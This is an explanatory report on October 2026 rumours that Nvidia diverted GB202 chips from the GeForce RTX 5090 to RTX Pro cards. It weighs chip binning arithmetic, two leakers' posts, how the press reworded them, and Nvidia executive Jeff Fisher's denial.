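# Nvidia's reported shift of GB202 chips from the GeForce RTX 5090 to RTX Pro cards, October 2026

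## The GB202 chip and the cards built on it

On 10 October 2026, two hardware leakers posting as MEGAsizeGPU and hongxing2020 reported that Nvidia would stop supplying its largest graphics chip, GB202, for the GeForce RTX 5090, its fastest gaming card, and keep the chip for its professional line, RTX Pro. *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand* (Lilly, 2026) repeated the claim the same day as an industry rumour. On 16 October, Jeff Fisher, a senior vice president at Nvidia, said in Taipei that the company had not discontinued the RTX 5090, but admitted that supply was constrained. Ten days later, the German overclocker der8auer relayed an account from an unnamed card maker, which said that Nvidia had never told it the RTX 5090 had reached end of life, the formal notice that production will stop, but that it could no longer order the parts to build one. TechRadar's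 *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* (2026) recounts all of this and points out that Nvidia could truthfully deny discontinuing the card while still sending the chips elsewhere.

Whether Nvidia can use GB202 chips in cards other than the RTX 5090 depends first on the hardware. The RTX 5090 and several professional cards share the GB202 design, but they do not all need chips of the same quality.

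### Who makes a graphics card

A graphics card is a circuit board with its own processor and memory. It plugs into a computer and takes over the work of drawing images or, increasingly, running AI models. The processor, or chip, is a single piece of silicon. Memory modules, small separate packages close around the chip, hold the data it works on. Every GB202 card uses GDDR7 modules. The board connects the chip to the modules and converts the computer's power supply to the low voltage the chip needs. A cooler removes the heat, up to 600 watts on the largest cards.

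Nvidia designs the GB202 but has no factory of its own, so TSMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, manufactures it. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make the memory modules. Card makers such as Asus and MSI (also called add-in-board partners, or AIBs) buy chips from Nvidia, design a board and a cooler, assemble the card and sell it under their own names. They appear to get the memory for the RTX 5090 through Nvidia as well, since the card maker in der8auer's account was used to ordering a GB202 chip and 32 GB of memory together as a kit. That company can't build RTX 5090s without kits, however many boards and coolers it has in stock.

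The professional cards also reach buyers partly through other companies. PNY, an American hardware company, added the RTX PRO 6000 and 5000 to its range in an announcement that TechPowerUp published, and Nvidia's product page for the RTX PRO 6000 refers buyers to a partner or to Nvidia's own marketplace. For both lines, though, TSMC delivers the chips to Nvidia, which decides how many go to each product and card maker, a decision called allocation. The allocation figures would settle most of the argument, but TechRadar notes that neither Fisher nor Nvidia has given them.

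### The chip

GB202 is the largest chip in the graphics branch of Blackwell, the generation that Nvidia brought to gaming cards in January 2025. Nvidia's *RTX Blackwell GPU Architecture* (2025) lists its area as 750 mm² and its transistor count as 92.2 billion. TSMC makes it on its 4N process, which HWCooling's *Blackwell* describes as a version of TSMC's N5 process modified for Nvidia.

The previous top gaming card, the RTX 4090, used a chip made with the same process. That chip measured 608.5 mm² and had 76.3 billion transistors. Density fell slightly with GB202, from about 125 million transistors per square millimetre to about 123 million, so all of its extra transistors come from its larger area. Extra area raises the cost because a larger chip is more likely to contain a manufacturing fault.

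The computing happens in the chip's streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* calls an SM the closest equivalent on a graphics chip to the core of an ordinary processor. Each SM contains 128 small arithmetic circuits, which Nvidia calls CUDA cores, along with four tensor cores for the matrix arithmetic of AI and one core for tracing rays of light. The full design has 192 SMs, and so 24,576 CUDA cores. The SMs are grouped in pairs, with eight pairs to a cluster and twelve clusters to the chip, and those in the same cluster share some drawing circuitry. An annotated photograph in Tom's Hardware's *GB202 die shot beautifully showcases Blackwell in all its glory* shows the clusters surrounding the cache, a store of fast memory in the middle of the chip. The full design has 128 MB of cache.

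Sixteen 32-bit memory controllers connect the chip to its memory modules, giving it a 512-bit bus. On the RTX 5090, each controller serves one 2 GB module, for a total of 32 GB. The RTX PRO 6000 reaches 96 GB by using two 3 GB modules per controller, one on each side of the board. Most of the visible difference between a gaming card and a professional one is in the memory and the board around the chip.

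### The products

Nvidia has put GB202 into at least nine cards.

| Card | Active units (of 192) | Memory | Power | Launch | Price at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce RTX 5090 | 170 | 32 GB | 575 W | January 2025 | $1,999 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 D (China) | 170 | 32 GB | 575 W | January 2025 | 16,499 yuan |
| GeForce RTX 5090 D V2 (China) | 170 | 24 GB | 575 W | August 2025 | 16,499 yuan |
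| RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition | 188 | 96 GB | 600 W | March 2025 | $8,565 (reseller) |
| RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q | 188 | 96 GB | 300 W | March 2025 | $8,565 (reseller) |
| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | 188 | 96 GB | 400–600 W | March 2025 | – |
| RTX PRO 6000D (China) | 156 | 84 GB | – | 2025 | – |
| RTX PRO 5500 | 170 | 84 GB | 600 W | September 2026 | $17,999 (reseller) |
| RTX PRO 5000 | 110 | 48 or 72 GB | 300 W | 2025 | $4,569 (reseller, 48 GB) |

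A dash means no confirmed figure. The GeForce prices are Nvidia's list prices. The professional prices come from American resellers and are a weaker guide to what Nvidia charges. CG Channel's *NVIDIA launches 72GB RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell GPU* (2025) repeats the reseller Connection's prices for the RTX PRO 6000 and 5000, and TechRadar found the RTX PRO 5500 price at another reseller, SHI. Even so, two cards with the same number of active units are priced at $1,999 and $17,999, which suggests an obvious motive for a shift.

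The three editions of the RTX PRO 6000 differ in power and cooling. The Workstation Edition is for desktops with a single card. The Max-Q runs at half the power so that up to four fit in one machine. The Server Edition has no fan and relies on the server's airflow. Nvidia announced them on 18 March 2025, and the first went on sale that April.

Nvidia's documents are inconsistent about how much of the chip these cards use. According to the text of Nvidia's architecture paper for the professional cards, the RTX PRO 6000 has the full GB202, which has 192 units. The specifications at the back of the paper list 188 units and 24,064 CUDA cores, and Nvidia's 2025 datasheet for the Server Edition lists the same core count. The lower figure is almost certainly right, since it appears in every detailed specification. If so, none of these cards has all its units switched on.

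The Chinese versions exist because of American export controls. For the RTX 5090 D, Nvidia kept all 170 units but limited the card's AI performance. For the D V2, it also cut the memory. A news item that the forum user harlan4096 (2025) reposted in *NVIDIA GB202 “Blackwell” 760mm² GPU die shot revealed* describes the chip in the RTX 5090 D as physically identical to the one in the RTX 5090, but labeled GB202-250 instead of GB202-300. The same supply of chips could therefore physically serve either card.

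The RTX PRO 5500 is the newest of the nine and the most important here. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*, reported on 14 September 2026 that Nvidia had quietly introduced it with 21,760 CUDA cores. The RTX 5090 has the same number. Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090*, published the same day, treated the new card as an RTX 5090 with more memory. That is a fair description of the chip but slightly overstated for the card, which has a different board and slower memory (1,398 GB per second against 1,792).

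### Why one design comes in several grades

TSMC makes chips on round silicon wafers 300 mm across and then cuts them apart. A wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 94 chips of GB202's size, 750 mm², if no area were wasted. Rectangular chips can't fill a circle, and a common approximation for the number lost at the edge is π × d / √(2A), where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the chip's area. For GB202 the loss is about 24 chips, which leaves roughly 70 per wafer.

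Some of the 70 chips will have defects. A speck of dust or a flaw in one of the many layers can ruin the circuit beneath it, and such defects fall more or less at random. If there are D defects per square centimetre on average, a chip of area A has an average of A × D, and the chance that it has none is e^(−A × D). TSMC does not publish a defect rate for 4N, so this example assumes 0.1 per square centimetre purely for illustration. GB202 covers 7.5 cm², so the average is 0.75 defects per chip, and the wafer divides as follows.

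| Defects in the chip | Share of chips | Chips out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 33 |
| One | 35% | 25 |
| Two | 13% | 9 |
| Three or more | 4% | 3 |

At the assumed rate of 0.1 defects per square centimetre, more than half of the chips have at least one fault. At half that rate about 48 of the 70 would be flawless, and at twice the rate only about 16. Chip size affects the result as much as the defect rate does. The chip in the next card down, the GeForce RTX 5080, covers 378 mm², and about 69% of those chips would be flawless at the assumed defect rate. Nvidia's product range is consistent with these estimates, since the RTX 5080 has all 84 of its chip's units active, while the RTX PRO 6000, the GB202 card with the most active units, has four disabled.

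Nvidia tests each chip, switches off the units that fail and sells the chip in a product that uses fewer units. Without this sorting, called binning, it would have to throw away most of its output. Binning is possible because the design repeats the same unit many times, so a chip with 191 good units can do the same work as one with 192, only slightly more slowly. Every product in Nvidia's range has an even number of active units, as one would expect if the company switches them off in pairs.

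The arithmetic only partly supports the popular account of binning, in which the best chips go to the RTX PRO 6000 and the rejects to the RTX 5090. An RTX PRO 6000 has 94 of its 96 pairs of units active, so a chip with up to two faulty pairs can still be used. If every defect fell inside a pair, about 67 of the 70 chips would qualify, but some defects fall elsewhere. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the pairs occupy 60% of the chip and that any defect in the other 40% (the cache, the memory controllers and the circuits shared within a cluster) disqualifies the chip from the top grade. About 51 of the 70 would then still qualify for the RTX PRO 6000, and about 19 would be used in a lesser card or discarded.

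If defects were the only factor, Nvidia would have far more top-grade chips than rejects at this rate. The actual split could differ because random defects tend to cluster on real wafers, which the simple formula ignores, and because a defect-free unit can still run too slowly or draw too much current. Nvidia has to sort for speed and current as well, since the Max-Q must run 188 units within 300 W, while the RTX 5090 has 575 W for 170. Nvidia may also switch off working units because it wants more of the cheaper cards than faulty chips alone would supply.

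The RTX PRO 5000 suggests that this happens at least sometimes. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell RTX Pro with up to 96GB of VRAM* lists the card with 110 active units, so 41 of the 96 pairs are off. Scattered defects would almost never disable that many at any plausible defect rate. Some of these chips may have lost whole clusters to a single fault or failed to meet speed or power requirements, but many probably had more working units than the card uses.

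### Which chips could move

Binning lets Nvidia sell a chip only in cards that require no more working units than the chip has. Nvidia also has to choose the card early, because chip companies normally disable units permanently before they ship the part. An RTX 5090 that has already left the factory generally can't supply a chip for an RTX Pro card, so the shift the leakers described concerns chips that Nvidia has not yet assigned.

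The RTX PRO 5500 is well suited to those chips. It needs 170 units and 96 MB of cache, the same as the RTX 5090, but appears to need fewer memory controllers. TechRadar reports that its 84 GB of memory consist of 28 modules of 3 GB, spread over both sides of the board. If two modules share each controller, as on the RTX PRO 6000, the card uses 14 controllers and a 448-bit bus, while the RTX 5090 needs all 16 controllers. A chip with one or two dead controllers could therefore be used in an RTX PRO 5500 but not in an RTX 5090. On the published figures, any chip that qualifies for the RTX 5090 also qualifies for the RTX PRO 5500. Nvidia may test chips further for the professional card, perhaps at its slightly higher power limit of 600 W, but it has not described any such tests.

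The RTX 5090 D and D V2 draw on the same grade, and their chips could move in the same way.

The other two destinations are possible but wasteful. A chip with 170 good units could go into the Chinese RTX PRO 6000D, which would leave 14 of them unused, or into an RTX PRO 5000, which would leave 60 unused, more than a third of its computing power. Nvidia lists the RTX PRO 5000's memory bandwidth as 1,344 GB per second, which at the usual speed of GDDR7 corresponds to 12 controllers, so a quarter of the bus would go unused too. These cards make more sense for chips with fewer than 170 good units, which could not have gone into an RTX 5090.

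Before Nvidia introduced the RTX PRO 5500 in September 2026, no professional card made full use of a chip with between 170 and 187 good units, and the RTX 5090 and its Chinese versions were the best uses for it. TechRadar calls the new card the first professional product to draw on exactly these chips. The leak followed less than four weeks after the card's introduction. The timing does not confirm the leak, but the reported shift would no longer waste a good deal of working silicon, as it would have a year earlier.

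Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) puts the three Chinese companies' orders for the RTX PRO 5500 at more than three million cards. At 70 chips per wafer, that would take about 43,000 wafers even if every chip were good enough to use. An order of this size could absorb all the chips of the grade that used to supply the RTX 5090, and also top-grade chips if Nvidia chose to disable parts of them.

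The RTX PRO 6000 needs 188 working units, which means all twelve clusters and no more than two bad pairs, along with the full 128 MB of cache and all 16 memory controllers. The RTX 5090 has only eleven active clusters and 96 MB of cache. A chip with a dead cluster can be used for an RTX 5090 or, according to the published figures, an RTX PRO 5500, but not for an RTX PRO 6000. Nvidia could therefore shift only those chips that meet the RTX PRO 6000's requirements and that it would otherwise have cut down to 170 units for the RTX 5090. The number of such chips depends on Nvidia's test results, which it does not publish.

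## The leakers' claim that GeForce gets no more GB202 chips

The hardware would allow Nvidia to move the chips, but the claim that it had decided to do so comes from two short posts on X. Much of the press treated the posts as a single report, although the two leakers made different claims and one could be right even if the other is wrong.

### The two posts

hongxing2020 posted first, citing a notice from a factory that the leaker did not name. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* (2026) gives the message in English: "Nvidia will no longer manufacture any RTX 5090 models, including the D variants." The rest concerns the next card down. An RTX 5080 with 24 GB of memory would become the top GeForce card, and Nvidia would discontinue the existing 16 GB version.

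MEGAsizeGPU, whose account name on X is Zed__Wang, was much briefer. Lilly reproduces the post: "All future GB202 supplies are RTX Pro exclusive."

Silva's *Nvidia rumoured to replace RTX 5080 with new 24GB model* links to a post by each leaker. X encodes the time of posting in each post's ID number, so the links show that hongxing2020 posted at 04:44 UTC on 10 October and MEGAsizeGPU at 07:08.

The factory notice covers which cards will continue, but not where the GB202 chips will go. Only MEGAsizeGPU claimed that they would go to RTX Pro. If that claim is true, RTX 5090 production must end once card makers use up the chips they already hold, so the claim implies the main part of the notice. But the notice could be true without the claim, because Nvidia could in principle have stopped the RTX 5090 and ordered fewer wafers from TSMC. MEGAsizeGPU's claim also allows for Nvidia keeping the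 RTX 5090 in its official range when nobody can build one.

Neither leaker gave a quantity, a date or a reason. Without knowing how many GB202 chips had been going into GeForce cards, readers can't tell from these posts how large the shift is. "Future supplies" could mean the next delivery or next year's. AI is mentioned in many of the headlines but in neither message as quoted.

### The case for believing them

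The claims fit the hardware well. The RTX 5090 D and D V2 use the same grade of chip as the RTX 5090, so if Nvidia wanted all of that grade for another product, it would have to end production of all three cards, as the notice describes. That other product, the RTX PRO 5500, existed by then. TweakTown's *NVIDIA debuts RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell workstation GPU* (2026) places it between the RTX PRO 5000 and 6000. A Tom's Hardware headline that September described the card as an RTX 5090 overhauled "for maximum AI margins".

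The proposed replacement also makes sense, because the RTX 5080 uses a smaller chip of a different design and Nvidia could improve it without using any GB202 chips. Its 16 GB of memory consists of eight 2 GB modules, and replacing them with 3 GB modules would give 24 GB with the same chip. Nvidia could have offered gamers a new top card with fairly little engineering work.

Retail stock and prices were largely consistent with a halt in supply. On the day of the leak, Lilly found nearly every RTX 5090 sold out at Best Buy, a large American retailer, and the four models still in stock started at $8,044.99. Olšan recalled in *Konec GeForce RTX 5090*, on the Czech site Cnews, that the card had been selling out and rising steeply in price before the leak, and suggested that demand might not have been the only cause.

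This last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because strong demand would also empty the shelves, and the card was scarce even when Nvidia was certainly supplying chips for it. Miranda (2026), in *NVIDIA mata la RTX 5090 para ganar más dinero con la IA*, describes it as practically impossible to buy throughout 2025, with typical prices of $2,600 to $3,000 in the months after launch. The price has risen a great deal since then, which suggests that the gap between supply and demand has widened, but either lower supply or higher demand could have caused that.

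The claim's fit with the hardware is better evidence, but a well-informed guess would fit about as well as a genuine leak. Anyone who had read about the RTX PRO 5500 in September could have worked out that its chips would have to come from the RTX 5090's supply.

### How the wording changed

The story spread within hours. Nerces (2026) published *NVIDIA abandonnerait la RTX 5090* on the French site Clubic about three hours after MEGAsizeGPU's post. The headline was a question with its verb in the conditional, which French journalists use for unconfirmed claims. The German site Hardwareluxx was also cautious. In *Neue NVIDIA-Gerüchte*, Niederste-Berg wrote of two new rumours, but he also used the term EOL, which normally refers to a formal notice. hongxing2020's factory notice might amount to one, but MEGAsizeGPU did not claim that there was a formal notice.

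The English-language outlets changed more. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had "ceased selling" GB202 chips for RTX 5090 cards, but hongxing2020's message was about making cards and did not mention chip sales. The article also said that, according to MEGAsizeGPU, the chips were going to "data center and professional graphics cards", but the post mentions only RTX Pro. The addition is partly defensible because the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition is made for data centres. But many readers will take "data center" to mean the large AI accelerators Nvidia is best known for, which use other chips and cannot use GB202. The article does state clearly that the claim is unverified.

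Both leakers described a complete stop, but Lilly, writing for HotHardware, said Nvidia was preparing to "wind down allocations" of the RTX 5090, which suggests a gradual reduction still to come. He also attributed the move to the AI boom, which is plausible but is his own interpretation.

Wccftech, a hardware news site, used the stronger verb "axing" for Nvidia's RTX 5090 production in its article's URL. Silva's KitGuru report links to that article, credits MEGAsizeGPU via Wccftech, and lists the RTX PRO 6000, 5500 and 5000 as the cards that would receive the chips. MEGAsizeGPU had named no models, and using chips of the RTX 5090's grade in the RTX PRO 5000 would be wasteful.

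By 12 October, coverage had become much less cautious. At Digital Foundry, Judd (2026), in *RTX 5090 GPUs discontinued by Nvidia*, still labelled the story a report, but called the card "discontinued" and said the chips were for "AI workstation cards". Miranda, at the Spanish-language site Hipertextual, was the least cautious. He wrote in his headline that Nvidia was killing the RTX 5090 to make more money from AI, and said the chips would go to "AI and data centres". He described the unnamed factory as Chinese and the two leakers as "multiple leakers" with good records. He also credited hongxing2020 with a post but linked to MEGAsizeGPU's account. Olšan's headline stated as fact that Nvidia had cancelled production.

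Tom's Hardware, Lilly, Silva and Miranda all base their reports on the same two posts, so the number of articles adds nothing to the evidence. The change of wording affected the argument that followed. Lilly (2026) reports in *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?* that when Nvidia replied, Fisher denied that the company had discontinued the card. "Discontinued" was mainly the press's word, and it is much closer in meaning to hongxing2020's notice than to MEGAsizeGPU's sentence about chip supplies.

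### Whether the second leaker confirms the first

Tom's Hardware wrote that MEGAsizeGPU had "confirmed" hongxing2020's report, which would be true only if MEGAsizeGPU had separate information. MEGAsizeGPU posted later, and could easily have read the first post and drawn the obvious conclusion about where the chips would go. The two leakers could also have heard it from the same person.

MEGAsizeGPU's post shows some sign of being independent of the notice. It says that GB202 chips will go only to RTX Pro cards, which the notice does not, and it leaves out the 24 GB RTX 5080, which a mere repetition would probably have included. This is slight evidence, since the RTX PRO 5500 made the restriction to RTX Pro easy to guess.

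How much the second leaker's post adds depends on whether it is independent of the first. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader initially gives the claim a 20% chance of being true, and that a leaker is three times as likely to post it if it is true as if it is false. One post raises the chance to about 43%. A second, fully independent post raises it to about 69%, but if the second leaker only repeated the first, it stays at 43%. Under these assumptions, the right figure is probably somewhere in between, and neither leaker has published anything that shows where.

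The leakers' track records help only a little. Tom's Hardware says hongxing2020 "tends to have insights into the graphics card market" but gives no example of a past success or failure, so this source has to be judged mainly on the factory notice.

MEGAsizeGPU has a more relevant history. Early in 2026 the same leaker claimed that Nvidia had cut the number of chips it supplied to card makers by 15 to 20%. HWCooling's *Nvidia to cut GPU production by 20%*, which passed on the claim, called MEGAsizeGPU "fairly reliable" and referred to the leaker's own sources. Both this claim and the October one were about Nvidia's supply of chips to other companies, so MEGAsizeGPU may well have contacts who can see that supply. The figure is unconfirmed, because Nvidia doesn't publish its allocations. Its later admission that RTX 5090 supply was constrained is consistent with a cut but doesn't show its size.

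An earlier supply-chain account indicated that the RTX 5090 would stay in production. Wccftech, citing the Hong Kong hardware site HKEPC, quoted a card maker on how Nvidia was dividing scarce memory among its gaming cards. According to the card maker, Nvidia would end production of the RTX 5070 Ti and two cheaper models, while the RTX 5090 and 5090 D V2 were not part of this ranking and would be affected only by the general shortage. Wccftech concluded that Nvidia meant to concentrate its main supply on four cards, including those two. If the October leak is right, Nvidia reversed that plan. The RTX PRO 5500 would be a good reason to do so, but people in the supply chain know only what Nvidia plans at the time, and those plans can change.

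### Earlier rumours about the same cards

Silva ended his report by warning that most of the many rumoured updates and refreshes of Nvidia's cards over the past generation had not happened. Several examples support him.

In 2025 there were reports that Nvidia was about to discontinue the RTX 5090. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 GPU Production Remains Normal*, published that November, rejected them and recalled similar reports from a few months before. Those earlier reports had also said that Nvidia was dropping the Founders Editions of the RTX 5080, 5070 and 5060, which it sells under its own name, but all three were still listed on Nvidia's marketplace. The RTX 5090 Founders Edition was not listed, so the marketplace check was least useful for the card in dispute. The October 2026 leak makes sense only if Nvidia kept supplying the RTX 5090 until then, so the 2025 reports of its end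 were wrong or at least very premature.

Rumours of a card above the RTX 5090 also proved wrong. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's rumored RTX 50 SUPER replacement teased as 'Mega' RTX 5090 GPU* relayed rumours of an RTX 5090 Ti or a new Titan for the third quarter of 2026, but the RTX 5090 was still at the top of the range when that quarter ended.

This is a poor record for rumours of this kind as a whole, but the October claim differs from most of them. A rumour about a new card proves wrong if Nvidia delays the card, changes its specifications or never approves it. A claim that Nvidia has stopped supplying a part describes something that has supposedly already happened, and people who order the part can notice. Such claims can still be wrong, as the false reports of 2025 show. Silva's warning is therefore good reason to doubt the 24 GB RTX 5080, and a somewhat weaker reason to doubt that GB202 supplies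 for GeForce have ended.

### What became of the 24 GB RTX 5080

Outsiders cannot see where Nvidia's GB202 chips go, so the best available test of the first half of hongxing2020's notice is the second half, which they can check by seeing whether a new card goes on sale.

The 24 GB card was already an old rumour. In 2025, TweakTown's *NVIDIA to EOL the RTX 5080, RTX 5070 Ti in October* predicted nearly the same thing, that Nvidia would retire the RTX 5080 that October and replace it with an RTX 5080 Super with 24 GB of memory, the same 10,752 CUDA cores and a price between $999 and $1,199. In November 2025 Wccftech noted that there was still no sign of the card, and early in 2026 HWCooling reported that Nvidia had probably cancelled the Super cards planned for that year. Someone inventing a factory notice in October 2026 could easily have copied this card from the earlier rumour to make the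 notice look convincing, so its inclusion was no evidence of inside knowledge.

The prediction looked sound for a few weeks. Miranda, drawing on Digital Foundry, wrote that the card might arrive under the Super name in the first quarter of 2027. In late October, an affiliate of Board Channels, a Chinese forum for people in the hardware supply chain, posted that the 24 GB RTX 5080 was about to replace the 16 GB version, possibly in January 2027. The post matched hongxing2020's claims about both the new card and the end of the old one, though it may have come from the same original source.

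The first setback came on 2 November, when Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5080 24GB Launch Rumor Hits A Major Roadblock*, relayed a report that Nvidia had not given card makers the design materials or test kits they needed to develop their own versions. He also noted that Nvidia had never announced the card. The missing kits would be stronger evidence against the rumor if the card were an entirely new product, but it mainly needed different memory modules. Even so, card makers have to test a changed board before selling it, and more than three weeks had passed since a factory had supposedly learned that this would be the top GeForce card.

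Nine days later, *Goodbye, 24GB RTX 5080?* (Lilly, 2026) passed on a report that Nvidia had scrapped the 24 GB card because GDDR7 had become too expensive, and had reactivated the 16 GB model. TechRadar's *'They don't want to sell you powerful cards, it's that simple'* also described the new card as apparently cancelled, again based on a rumour. If these reports are right, the notice was wrong to predict that the 24 GB card would launch and that the 16 GB model would be discontinued.

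That should lower confidence in the notice. hongxing2020 attributed all the claims to one document, and the part that outsiders could check appears to be wrong. If the factory misunderstood Nvidia's plans for the RTX 5080, or if there was no notice, the claim about the RTX 5090 also loses its basis.

But the notice may also have been accurate on 10 October and out of date a month later. The word "reactivate" in the November report implies that Nvidia had stopped the 16 GB card or arranged to stop it, as the notice claimed. So although the report undermines hongxing2020's prediction, it also gives some evidence that there was such a plan. This evidence deserves only modest weight, because the report is unconfirmed too and its wording may be loose.

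One half of the notice could also be true and the other false, because the RTX 5080 does not use GB202. Cancelling a 24 GB RTX 5080 would not free any GB202 chips for the RTX 5090. But the two claims may be connected through memory supply, which would favour the leakers. The 24 GB card would have needed eight 3 GB memory modules, and the RTX PRO 5500 needs 28 of the same capacity, enough for three and a half of the gaming cards. If these modules are scarce or expensive, making more RTX Pro cards would leave fewer of them for GeForce, so a shift towards RTX Pro could have contributed to the cancellation of the 24 GB RTX 5080. None of the reports makes this connection, and a rise in memory prices could explain the cancellation just as well without any shift.

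MEGAsizeGPU did not predict anything about the RTX 5080 in the quoted post, so the cancellation counts against MEGAsizeGPU only to the extent that the post relied on hongxing2020's notice.

The cancellation of the 24 GB card gives Nvidia more reason than it had in October to keep at least a few RTX 5090s in production. Under the October plan, gamers would have lost the RTX 5090 but gained the 24 GB card. If RTX 5090 production stopped completely now, the top GeForce card would be the 16 GB RTX 5080, which has half the memory of the RTX 5090 and just under half its CUDA cores. Nvidia might still accept that if RTX Pro buyers will take every GB202 it can get.

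## Nvidia's denial that the RTX 5090 has been discontinued

On 16 October 2026, six days after the leak, reporters asked Jeff Fisher, Nvidia's senior vice president for personal computing, whether it was true. He answered on the sidelines of a party in Taipei marking the first sales of computers built around RTX Spark, a new Nvidia processor.

### What Fisher said

Taiwan's Central News Agency gave the fuller account, which Newtalk新聞 published as *傳旗艦顯卡RTX 5090停產 輝達高層駁斥* (2026). When asked, Fisher denied that the RTX 5090 was about to reach end of life. He said Nvidia would keep shipping the card and that it was still a "super important part" of the range, a phrase the agency also printed in English. He conceded that supply was tight, but said this was a problem for the whole industry and that his team was doing all it could to get products to market.

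羽神翼 (2026), in *NVIDIA：GeForce RTX 5090沒有停產，會繼續出貨*, covered the same interview for the gaming site 4Gamers. The article includes the same denial, promise of further shipments and admission about supply, along with a remark the agency left out, that the RTX 5090's chip has other variants. In both accounts, Fisher gives no number of cards and does not explain how Nvidia divides new GB202 chips among its products.

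The remark about variants is the closest Fisher came to addressing the leakers' claim about RTX Pro, and its meaning is uncertain. 羽神翼 put the Chinese for "'s chip" in brackets, which suggests that the reporter added it. Without it, Fisher said only that the RTX 5090 has other variants, and he could have meant the Chinese D and D V2. He was probably acknowledging that GB202 also goes into professional cards, because the sentence begins with "although", and rival uses for the chip would cast doubt on the RTX 5090's future in a way that a Chinese version hardly would. That use of GB202 was already public, and acknowledging it leaves open which cards get priority.

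### How his words reached English readers

Fisher presumably spoke English, the Taiwanese reporters wrote in Chinese, and the English-language press then translated their reports into English. Lilly quoted the 4Gamers article as translated by Uniko's Hardware, an account on X. On 17 October, Tom's Hardware published *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages*, which drew on 4Gamers and another Taiwanese site, SJTV, and called the interview "purported". Tom's Hardware and many other outlets had asked Nvidia for an official comment but got none.

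The interview very likely took place, since several Taiwanese outlets reported it and the Central News Agency had a photographer there. The exact wording is less certain. Both Taiwanese reports use 停產, which literally means "stop production" and is also the ordinary Chinese for "discontinue". An English speaker can deny that a card has been discontinued while its production is paused, but the Chinese sentence seems to rule out a pause as well. The agency's report uses the English phrase "End of Life" in the question, so Fisher may have been denying only that formal status.

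Lilly went a little further than the Taiwanese reports, writing that Fisher had confirmed that manufacturing and shipments to partners were continuing. The Chinese word partly supports "manufacturing", but neither Taiwanese account mentions partners. That matters because the main dispute is whether card makers still get the parts. Fisher's reported words would still be true if Nvidia were only shipping RTX 5090s from finished stock or supplying a few favoured companies.

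### The case for believing him

Fisher runs the business responsible for the RTX 5090, so he should know whether Nvidia has discontinued the card, whereas the factory behind hongxing2020's notice would know only what Nvidia had told it. Fisher also spoke under his own name as an executive of a listed company, and a lie about its best-known gaming card could damage Nvidia. The two leakers post under pseudonyms and risk only their reputations. Fisher's answer was direct, and he volunteered that supply was short, which he had no obvious need to do if he only wanted to reassure customers.

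The rumour's history also supports him. Reports in 2025 that Nvidia was about to drop the RTX 5090 proved wrong, and the 24 GB RTX 5080 that was supposed to replace it has apparently been cancelled.

He also gave a commercial reason for Nvidia to keep supporting gamers. According to Newtalk新聞, he said that without GeForce there would be no Nvidia as it is today, because GeForce led to CUDA and CUDA made the AI boom possible. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming graphics cards to do general calculation. Games need the same simple operation on millions of pixels at once, and the hardware for that also suits the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Gamers paid to develop this hardware and put it into millions of homes and laboratories, where researchers could try CUDA without buying anything special. The best-known example is AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep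 learning boom in 2012 and was trained on two GeForce cards.

This history is sound, but it only gives Nvidia a reason to keep selling GeForce cards in general, and Fisher needed a reason to keep selling the RTX 5090. A student can learn CUDA on an RTX 5060, and the RTX Pro cards also run CUDA, so moving GB202 chips to them would not shrink the platform. A better argument for the RTX 5090 is that it has twice the memory of the next GeForce card down, which makes it the natural choice for people who develop AI models on their own computers. Neither Taiwanese account reports Fisher making that argument, and it would be awkward for him because those people are potential RTX Pro customers.

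### What the denial rules out

Fisher's answer contradicts hongxing2020, who claimed that Nvidia would make no more RTX 5090s. They could both be right only if the factory notice described a pause in production and Fisher was talking about the card's formal status.

Fisher's promise of continued shipments conflicts less directly with the claim by MEGAsizeGPU, who said that all future GB202 supplies would go to RTX Pro. Existing stocks could keep RTX 5090s reaching shops for weeks or months, and during that time outsiders would see a few cards at very high prices whether or not MEGAsizeGPU was right. But Fisher set no end date, so his promise and MEGAsizeGPU's claim cannot both hold in the long run.

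The denial would be consistent with a large cut in supply, as long as Nvidia kept making some cards. Suppose, with invented figures, that Nvidia had been supplying 10,000 GB202 chips a month for the RTX 5090 and reduced that to 500. Fisher could truthfully say that Nvidia had not discontinued the card and was still shipping it, even while a card maker that received none of the 500 was unable to order any. MEGAsizeGPU would be wrong about "all", but right that supply had fallen sharply, which is what matters to most buyers.

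The industry-wide shortage that Fisher mentioned could explain why Nvidia has fewer parts than it wants, but not how it divides them between the RTX 5090 and RTX Pro cards. If Nvidia were cutting production of every GB202 card by the same proportion, the RTX Pro cards would be as hard to get as the RTX 5090. Yet Nvidia had introduced the RTX PRO 5500, another card that uses the same chips, a month before Fisher spoke.

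His silence on allocation should not count heavily against him. The agency's report mentions only a question about end of life, and nobody appears to have asked how many chips card makers would get. Companies also rarely disclose such figures. Still, he could have denied the leak without giving figures by saying that RTX 5090 supply had not been cut in favour of other products, and neither report contains such a statement.

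### What der8auer heard

Ten days after Fisher spoke, der8auer published the account of the unnamed card maker that had received no end-of-life notice but could no longer order parts for the RTX 5090. He got it from his own contacts rather than from the two posts on X. TweakPC's *RTX 5090 laut Aussagen eines NVIDIA-Partners vor dem Aus* (2026) described the ordering problem as affecting card makers in general and added the word "currently", which means orders could resume.

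The card maker's account casts serious doubt on the reassuring reading of Fisher's remarks but does not contradict what he literally said. A missing notice would be consistent with Nvidia having stopped or nearly stopped supplying a card it still officially sells, but also with a temporary gap in supply. The account does not show which occurred, and this company might have lost its share while larger ones kept theirs.

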